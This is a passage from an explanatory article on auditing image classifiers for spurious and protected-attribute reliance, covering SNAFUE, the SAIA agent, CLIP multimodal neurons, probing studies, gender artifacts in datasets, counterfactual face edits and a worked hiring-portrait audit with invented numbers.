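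One of the wrong guesses may have identified a real dependency. SNAFUE's guess for "punching bag" was boxing gloves, which often appear next to punching bags, so the network may well rely on them. The guess was scored only against the potted plant, because planting a dependency lets researchers check only guesses about that dependency.

By the end of the contest, people had identified every patch and natural object in the original set with at least one method, but the styles remained difficult to identify. This is a significant gap for auditors because a classifier may depend on skin texture or the look of a particular camera, which are much more like styles than like objects such as forks.

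### An agent that tests its own guesses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, which begins with realistic pictures. It introduces SAIA, a program in which a language model plans and runs experiments on a classifier. SAIA has access only to the classifier's scores, not its gradients or hidden units.

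1. The agent looks at the photographs that score highest for a class, such as "suit", and lists possible cues.
2. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones to change one cue at a time, and compares the scores.
3. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty contain the object itself.
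4. An image generator makes the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the two groups don't differ enough, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a suit detector preferred corporate settings. But some suits in offices scored low, and some suits elsewhere scored high. After further tests, the agent concluded that the detector preferred suits worn by men. In the examples on Li and colleagues' poster, pictures expected to score high under the new conclusion scored 0.65 to 0.75, and those expected to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27.

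The agent can take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what such an agent can do now.

### The 130 test models

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 detectors with 18 kinds of planted reliance, on such things as an object's colour or material, its setting, and the sex or age of the person with it. Each detector combines two existing models. The first gives the object a score *s*. The second checks whether the chosen attribute is present, and the final score is

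*s* if the attribute is present, and (1 − *α*)*s* if it is absent

A bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.4 elsewhere with *α* = 0.5, and 0.08 with *α* = 0.9. These figures multiply the score by 1 − *α*, the factor given on the poster. The paper's main text multiplies it by *α*, which would make a larger *α* mean a weaker reliance. The poster's factor agrees with the paper's description of 0.9 as the stronger setting and with an appendix in which accuracy collapses at high values of *α*.

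The main measure was how well a description predicts whether the detector scores each of 20 new pictures high or low. SAIA did better than three alternatives: a description based only on the top-scoring photographs, an earlier agent that experiments but doesn't check its conclusion, and the best of ten runs of such an agent. Its results improved over the rounds towards those of the true description. The measure favours SAIA somewhat, because the agent uses nearly the same test to decide when to stop. But the best of the ten runs was also chosen with that test, so selection alone is unlikely to explain SAIA's lead.

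In a separate comparison, GPT-4 received the true description and selected the closer of two candidates. With *α* = 0.9, it selected SAIA's description over those of the alternatives in 59% to 62% of cases, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

SAIA did worse on detectors with *counterfactual* reliances, which reverse the usual associations, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. Its scores on these still improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit which guesses it generates. The image generator also makes these reliances harder to find, because it almost always draws a man when prompted with "a person wearing a tie". An agent that finds mainly the biases that match its priors could miss an unusual one when auditing a model in use.

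To study the generator's influence, the researchers made it replace "a person" with "a man" in a chosen share of requests and with "a woman" in the rest. The agent still identified a tie detector's preference for men at every setting they tried, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men, because a set of pictures showing only men gave it no women to compare them with. In another test, half of the image requests produced unrelated images, and the agent noticed in 80% of those cases.

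### Cues that can stand in for each other

Ten further detectors relied on two attributes each. Five gave a full score only when both attributes were present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes for four of these five detectors, and the earlier agent did so for none. The other five gave a full score when either attribute was present, as in an image of a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes for only one of these.

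The second kind is hard to detect with any intervention test that changes one attribute at a time. If an editor removes the beach behind a wooden bench, the score stays the same because the bench is still wooden. If the editor then restores the beach and makes the bench metal, the score still doesn't change. Each test suggests that the attribute doesn't matter, and only changing both at once lowers the score. SAIA concluded that the bench detector responded more strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings, perhaps because those are often made of wood.

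A dumbbell classifier could behave the same way, using either an arm or a gym as supporting evidence. Removing the arm from a gym photograph would then reveal no dependence, even though the classifier would miss a dumbbell lying alone on a kitchen floor.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with no planted dependencies. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by conventional classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8, which the researchers used as a detector for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The poster describes this last reliance more fully, as one on walking poses seen from the side at urban crossings.

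The researchers then collected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and class | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
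| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences are in the same direction, but they vary greatly in size. For teachers in real photographs, the gap is 0.02. CLIP's similarity scores vary little, and programs that use CLIP as a classifier typically multiply them by 100 before the softmax. A gap of 0.02 would then change the odds relative to a label whose score stayed the same by a factor of *e*², or about seven. Whether that changes the predicted label depends on how close the other labels' scores are.

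The pedestrian result is much larger, and more worrying if it holds, because drivers are least likely to expect someone crossing away from a crosswalk. But the two groups contained different photographs, and people at crossings may be nearer to the camera, better lit or less hidden by parked cars. The description also combines the pose with the place, so the averages don't show how much the crosswalk alone contributes. Painting out the crosswalk in the same photographs and running YOLOv8 again would separate its effect from the others.

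### Gradients or realistic edits

Feature visualisation looks for the cue in an image built from the network's own gradients, while SAIA tests guesses on realistic pictures. Nobody seems to have run both on the same models, and SAIA's own test models would not give a fair comparison. Their second component answers yes or no, so a tiny change to the image almost never alters its answer. The gradient of the final score is therefore

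∇(score) = ∇*s* or (1 − *α*)∇*s*

Both gradients point in the same direction, which depends only on the object. Gradient ascent on a detector that responds more strongly to birds on beaches would therefore not tend to add a beach, however strong the effect. A fair comparison needs a network that learned its dependency during training, as Casper and colleagues' network did.

On that network, SNAFUE comes nearest to an intervention on realistic pictures, because it pastes pieces of real photographs into other photographs and keeps the pieces that change the network's answer. It beat the best form of feature visualisation on natural objects, 77% to 45%, but lost to it on patches, 29% to 62%, probably because it can find only what appears in its collection of photographs. Even when the researchers added the patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten for only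 two of the four.

SAIA has a similar limit. It can test only cues that its language model proposes and its image tools can draw, and the model would be unlikely to propose a smiley face in the corner of a photograph as a cue for a bullfrog detector. An image made from the network's gradients could suggest that cue even if nobody had thought of it. Pasting the smiley face into ordinary photographs would then show whether the detector relies on it.

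## Audits for protected and proxy attributes

An auditor looking for protected attributes in a company's classifier has no list of planted cues to check the findings against. Researchers have nonetheless used visualisation to find units in widely used models that respond to ethnicity, religion, sex or age. Some looked at generated images and others only at photographs, and very few measured whether the units affect the model's decisions.

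### Ethnicity, religion and region in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. For each unit they looked at feature visualisations, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable.

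Some units in CLIP responded to gender or age, and others to the symbols, buildings and texts of one religion. About 4% responded to a region of the world, including its place names, architecture, clothing and the faces of its most common ethnic group. CLIP represented ethnicity mostly through these regional units. A generated image for a South African unit contained the word "Imbewu", and the researchers then learned that this was the name of a South African television drama. Feature visualisation can therefore reveal things that researchers did not already know.

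Some units linked a group of people with something harmful. One responded to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack" as well as "Islam" and "Muslim". OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, mentions another that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI expected such associations to persist in systems built on CLIP, but did not measure their effects.

An image that maximises a unit's activation can mislead an auditor, as a unit for East Africa shows. Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 pictures by content, without knowing how strongly each one activated the unit. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from people of a particular ethnicity. Activation maximisation would tend to produce a flag or a name, so an auditor could miss the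 response that matters most for photographs of people.

The researchers also steered some images towards a theme, such as faces, by maximising

*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of activations in an earlier layer, and *f* turns them into the unit's activation. The gradient ∇*f* measures how sensitive the unit is to each of these activations, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weights *w* come from a linear classifier that separates photographs of faces from other pictures. The second term therefore rewards face-like activations, but mainly those that also raise the unit's activation.

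An image made this way contains a face because the researchers asked for one. The face's ethnicity or expression is better evidence about the unit, although the photographs used to produce *w* may also have influenced it.

Goh and colleagues tested how units for sensitive attributes affect CLIP's output, but only for words about emotions. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, so they could calculate which image units raise the score of a sentence such as "I feel pressured". A unit for Asian culture contributed to "pressured", and a unit for overweight people contributed to "confident". As a check, they took the top unit for each emotion they presented, raised its activation with a blank image as input, and confirmed that the word's score rose. This shows that the top units can affect the output, but the units for sensitive attributes were not necessarily among them. They did not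 change anyone's ethnicity in a photograph, so the experiment does not show how CLIP would score pictures of Asian people.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports an intervention test for written words in CLIP. One unit responded to waste containers and to the words "trash" and "garbage". When the researchers added "trash" to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, CLIP labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers. An auditor could investigate ethnicity the same way, by finding a unit that responds to it and then editing photographs to see whether the labels change.

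Finding a unit for a sensitive topic does not show that a model is prejudiced. Goh and colleagues give the example of a hate speech unit, which might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. Failing to find a unit is not reassuring either. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but never found a San Francisco unit. A network could similarly spread its encoding of race across many units.

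### Face units found through photographs

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a program that writes a short description of each unit. It uses photographs, not generated images. MILAN takes the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, marks the regions responsible, and looks for the description *d* that maximises

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*)

where *E* is the set of marked photographs. The first term favours descriptions that people would give to those regions. The second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any unit, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

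The researchers applied MILAN to 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet whose makers had blurred faces to protect privacy. They selected the units whose descriptions contained words such as "face", "nose" or "eyes", and inspected each by hand using unblurred photographs. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Some units in the blurred-face networks seemed to respond more strongly, though not exclusively, to female faces or Asian faces.

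Blurring the training photographs reduced the number of face units by a third but did not eliminate them. The researchers did not test whether these units affected any classification, but they did run such a test on units for written text. They trained a small network on photographs of ten classes, half of which had the correct label printed in a corner, and tested it on photographs with random labels. It classified 58.8% correctly. Switching off 13 text units raised this by 4.9 percentage points, while switching off units regardless of their description raised it by less than one point. The text units had therefore contributed to the errors. A similar test for the face units would be to switch them off and compare how the output changes for different groups of people.

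*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also uses photographs, sorting them by how strongly they activate a unit and highlighting the regions responsible with heat maps. The researchers applied this method to a well-known hair-colour test based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender was already known to be an unwanted cue in the test, but the sorted photographs also revealed a racial bias that the researchers believe nobody had reported before. Sorting photographs can therefore expose a protected attribute that an auditor was not looking for. Editing the photographs would then show whether the attribute itself changes the predicted hair colour.

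Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Teotia and others, of models built specifically for faces, as an example of using feature visualisation to reveal reliance on facial attributes. That study matched units with labelled sample photographs of facial concepts, so its main evidence is about what the models encode rather than what they rely on.

### Reading age, gender and race from activations

An auditor can also test whether a network encodes protected attributes without looking at individual units. In a Princeton master's thesis, Roberts (2018) ran police mugshots through three networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a simple linear classifier to predict each person's race, gender and age from the activations near the output. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after training on 759 photographs of 200 people.

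| Network | Race | Gender | Age, in five bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 54.0 |
| Inception v3 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 53.6 |
| Most common answer every time | about 77 | about 84 | about 42 |

The last row is needed to interpret the others, because 77% of the photographs showed African-Americans and 84% of the people were men. The age figure in that row is inferred from the 42.3% at which several of Roberts's networks got stuck. For gender, ResNet-50's activations reduced errors from about 16% to 7%. Roberts had cropped the hair out of the photographs, so hairstyle is an unlikely explanation. ImageNet's labels do not include race or gender, but the networks had learned features that distinguish them.

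Roberts left open whether the networks represent race itself or only simpler features that vary with it, such as colour. Roberts also left for later work the question of whether these features influence decisions in a new task.

In *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps* (2023), Krug, Olson and Stober map how a network's activations differ between demographic groups. They ran faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age, through VGG16. For each group, they calculated every channel's average activation and subtracted the average over all groups. They then drew the channels as points on a disc, placing channels with similar activity close together and colouring them red for above-average activity and blue for below-average activity.

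The maps for men and women are almost exact opposites, but this follows from the arithmetic. If two equally large groups have average activations *a* and *b*, subtracting the overall average leaves

*a* − (*a* + *b*)/2 = (*a* − *b*)/2 and *b* − (*a* + *b*)/2 = −(*a* − *b*)/2

Any two groups would produce opposite maps, so the strength of the colours is better evidence. The colours were stronger for race, gender and age than for groups of randomly chosen people. Krug and colleagues recommend the maps as an overview for spotting likely biases, but say the maps do not show which patterns are responsible for them.

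Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, added ResNet50 and InceptionV3, which are newer than VGG16 but date from 2015. They divided the faces into 126 groups, one for every combination of seven races, nine age ranges and two genders. Average activation differed most between ages. Gender differences appeared mainly in middle-aged groups, perhaps because hairstyles, make-up and facial hair differ most at those ages.

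Krug and Stober also trained linear classifiers to identify a person's group from the activations. In the middle layers, the classifiers did very well on the photographs they had trained on but much worse on new ones. They interpret this as a bias too weak for a linear classifier to separate reliably. Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the classifiers had millions of adjustable weights and at most about 14,500 training photographs. The task was also much harder than Roberts's, because a correct answer required getting all three attributes right.

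None of these measurements shows that a decision uses the attribute. In the chest X-ray experiments described at the start, the activations revealed the patient's sex, but the disease classifiers barely used it.

### Why proxies are hard to see

A visualisation may show a cue clearly without showing that the cue is connected with a protected attribute. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the person in a photograph was labelled male or female, and hid different parts of the photographs. The labels record how other people perceived the person's gender. The table shows results for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each score is the probability that the network rates a random photograph labelled female as more likely to have that label than a random one labelled male. Guessing gives 50%.

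| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's silhouette blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette alone | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
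| The size and position of a rectangle around the person | 58.0% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The last result uses only three numbers per photograph. Meister and colleagues suggest it arises because many photographs labelled male show grassy sports fields, while many labelled female show a person, often with lighter skin, close to the camera. On average, people labelled female also filled 18% of the picture, compared with 13% for people labelled male. In a second collection, OpenImages, the score was still about 63% when a rectangle covered the person.

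These results show that the photographs contain many cues to gender. Meister and colleagues point out that a classifier trained for another purpose will not necessarily use these cues, or cause harm if it does. But if it does use them, people may not notice from feature visualisations, because an image with a green background looks like a sports field and gives a viewer little reason to think of gender.

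Long hair in a generated image can be easy to recognise but hard to interpret. Suppose that images generated to lower a portrait classifier's score show long hair. The classifier may respond to hair length on anyone, to signs that a person is a woman (of which hair is the most visible in the image), or to both. All three classifiers could produce the same image, just as two dumbbell classifiers that rely on different concepts can share an ideal image.

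Removing the obvious signs of gender from photographs is not a reliable solution. Meister and colleagues studied a method that trains a second network to erase the pixels that reveal gender. Only 23.2% of the erased pixels belonged to people, and the rest were in the background. The method therefore also removed parts of the scene that a classifier might need to recognise objects. An auditor who edits only the person leaves the gender cues in the background. Even if this edit does not change the score, the classifier may still treat men and women differently because of where they tend to be photographed.

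### Changing one facial trait at a time

Image generators let an auditor change a trait in a face and keep most of the picture the same. In an early example, *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that detects smiles, which they had trained on photographs of celebrities. They used a generator *G* that turns a list of numbers *h* into a realistic face. For each trait they found a direction *d* such that adding *d* to the list adds the trait to the face. The effect of the trait on the smile score *f* is the average of

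*f*(*G*(*h* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*h*))

over many generated faces. They also counted how often the edit changed the classifier's answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" or the reverse.

Changing several traits other than smiling in generated faces affected the classifier's answers. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on those traits than detecting them in its activations, because the experimenters changed the picture and measured the output. The study was a proof of concept on celebrity-like faces, so the effects may be larger or smaller for photographs of other people.

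The measurement is reliable only if the edit changes a single trait. A generator learns from photographs which traits occur together, so it may change several at once. *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (2016) describes this problem for CelebA, which has no photographs of women with beards. When the researchers tried to add beards to women's faces, an earlier method they used for comparison treated short hair as part of having a beard. If a classifier's score changed after such an edit, an auditor could not tell whether the beard or the hair was responsible. Newer generators produce much more realistic pictures, but their edits may still change more than one trait.

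*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes a test for such side effects. The method alters a face until one classifier's output changes, then runs the altered face through classifiers for other traits. A score of 1 means the second classifier's output changed as much as the first one's. The score for smiling and high cheekbones was 0.90. The score for lipstick and "male" was about −0.4, whichever of the two the researchers targeted, so altering a face to raise the lipstick classifier's output also lowered the "male" classifier's output.

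These numbers may arise because the edit changed both traits in the picture, or because the second classifier relies on the first trait. A smile lifts the cheeks, so the link with cheekbones may be partly correct. People can help separate the two explanations by comparing the original and edited faces and reporting whether anything else in the picture changed.

This check is harder in medical imaging. Meister and colleagues mention research on predicting gender, race and age from subtle cues in chest and hand X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. An auditor who cannot see these cues will not recognise them in a feature visualisation and cannot confirm by eye that an edit has removed them. In 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues instead removed the attribute from the activations for chest X-rays. This avoids editing the picture but tests only what later layers do with those activations.

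### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A recruitment website uses a classifier to judge whether portraits look professional, and accepts a portrait if its logit is above zero. An auditor wants to know whether the classifier disadvantages women.

1. **Find a suspicion.** The auditor generates images that lower the logit, and many of them show long hair. Because these images are only exploratory, the auditor collects 400 new portraits of short-haired people, half of them women, for a confirmatory test.
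2. **Edit the suspected cue.** An editing program lengthens the hair in every portrait. The logit falls by 0.60 on average. The classifier now rejects 38 portraits that it had accepted and accepts 6 that it had rejected.
3. **Measure the noise.** The same program redraws the hair at its original length. The logit falls by 0.15, with 9 new rejections and 7 new acceptances, so editing lowers the score a little even when the hair stays short.
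4. **Check for side effects.** People who do not know the purpose of the audit compare each long-haired version with its short-haired control. They notice another change, such as a weaker smile, in 60 pairs. The auditor repeats the calculation without those pairs.

The effect of hair length is the difference between the two edits:

−0.60 − (−0.15) = −0.45

If this difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 across portraits, the standard error is 1.2/√400 = 0.06 and the 95% confidence interval is about −0.57 to −0.33. Without the 60 doubtful pairs, the effect is −0.43, so side effects that people can see do not explain it. After the changes in the control edits are subtracted, longer hair leads to 30 fewer acceptances out of 400, or 7.5%.

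The auditor now knows that the hair edit matters, but not whether it works through perceived gender. Longer hair may make more of the faces look like women's. The auditor therefore edits the face as well, producing four versions of each portrait. The program redraws both the face and the hair in every version, so that all four carry similar traces of editing. The auditor also asks people to confirm that each face looks like a man's or a woman's as intended. The average logits are as follows.

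| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Face looks like a man's | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Face looks like a woman's | 1.15 | 0.70 |

Long hair lowers the logit by 0.45 for both kinds of face. Changing the face lowers it by 0.05 at both hair lengths. If the standard error is again 0.06, the face could easily have no effect, though a small one remains possible. If hair had mattered only because it made people look like women, its effect would have almost disappeared within each row. A low score in only one cell would have suggested that the combination of face and hair mattered, which separate edits can miss.

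The classifier can still disadvantage women. Suppose that 70% of the women and 10% of the men who use the website have long hair. The average difference in logit due to hair is then

0.45 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.27

The auditor compares this with the scores of real, unedited portraits, where women score 0.50 lower than men on average. If the effects are additive, hair accounts for 0.27 of the gap and the face for perhaps 0.05, which leaves 0.18 unexplained. This remainder could come from the background, the pose or the distance from the camera, all of which Meister and colleagues found to vary with gender. The auditor can generate more images to look for these cues and test each cue in the same way.

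Testing many cues can produce false alarms. If the images suggest 20 cues and none of them matters, about one will still appear to have an effect at the 95% level. The auditor should use stricter intervals or retest any positive result on new portraits.

### Auditors outside the company

An auditor who works for a regulator or a customer has a further reason to test the model on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a model's owner can alter its feature visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They think such tampering may rarely be plausible in practice, but an auditor cannot rule it out by looking at the visualisations, and so cannot base conclusions on them.

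Feature visualisation also usually requires gradients, which a company may not want to share. Goh and colleagues also had difficulty making it work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why. Paired edits need only the classifier's output for each picture, which is all that Li and colleagues' agent used. If the company provides only the final label, an auditor can still count how often the label changes, but will usually need more photographs because small changes in score are no longer visible.

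For proxies that nobody has thought of, Meister and colleagues recommend measuring a classifier's performance separately for each group. An auditor can do this with real photographs, without naming a cue or generating an image. The comparison may show that the classifier rejects more women than men, but the women's portraits may differ in ways relevant to the task. Paired edits can then show how much of the difference in rejections comes from a particular cue.
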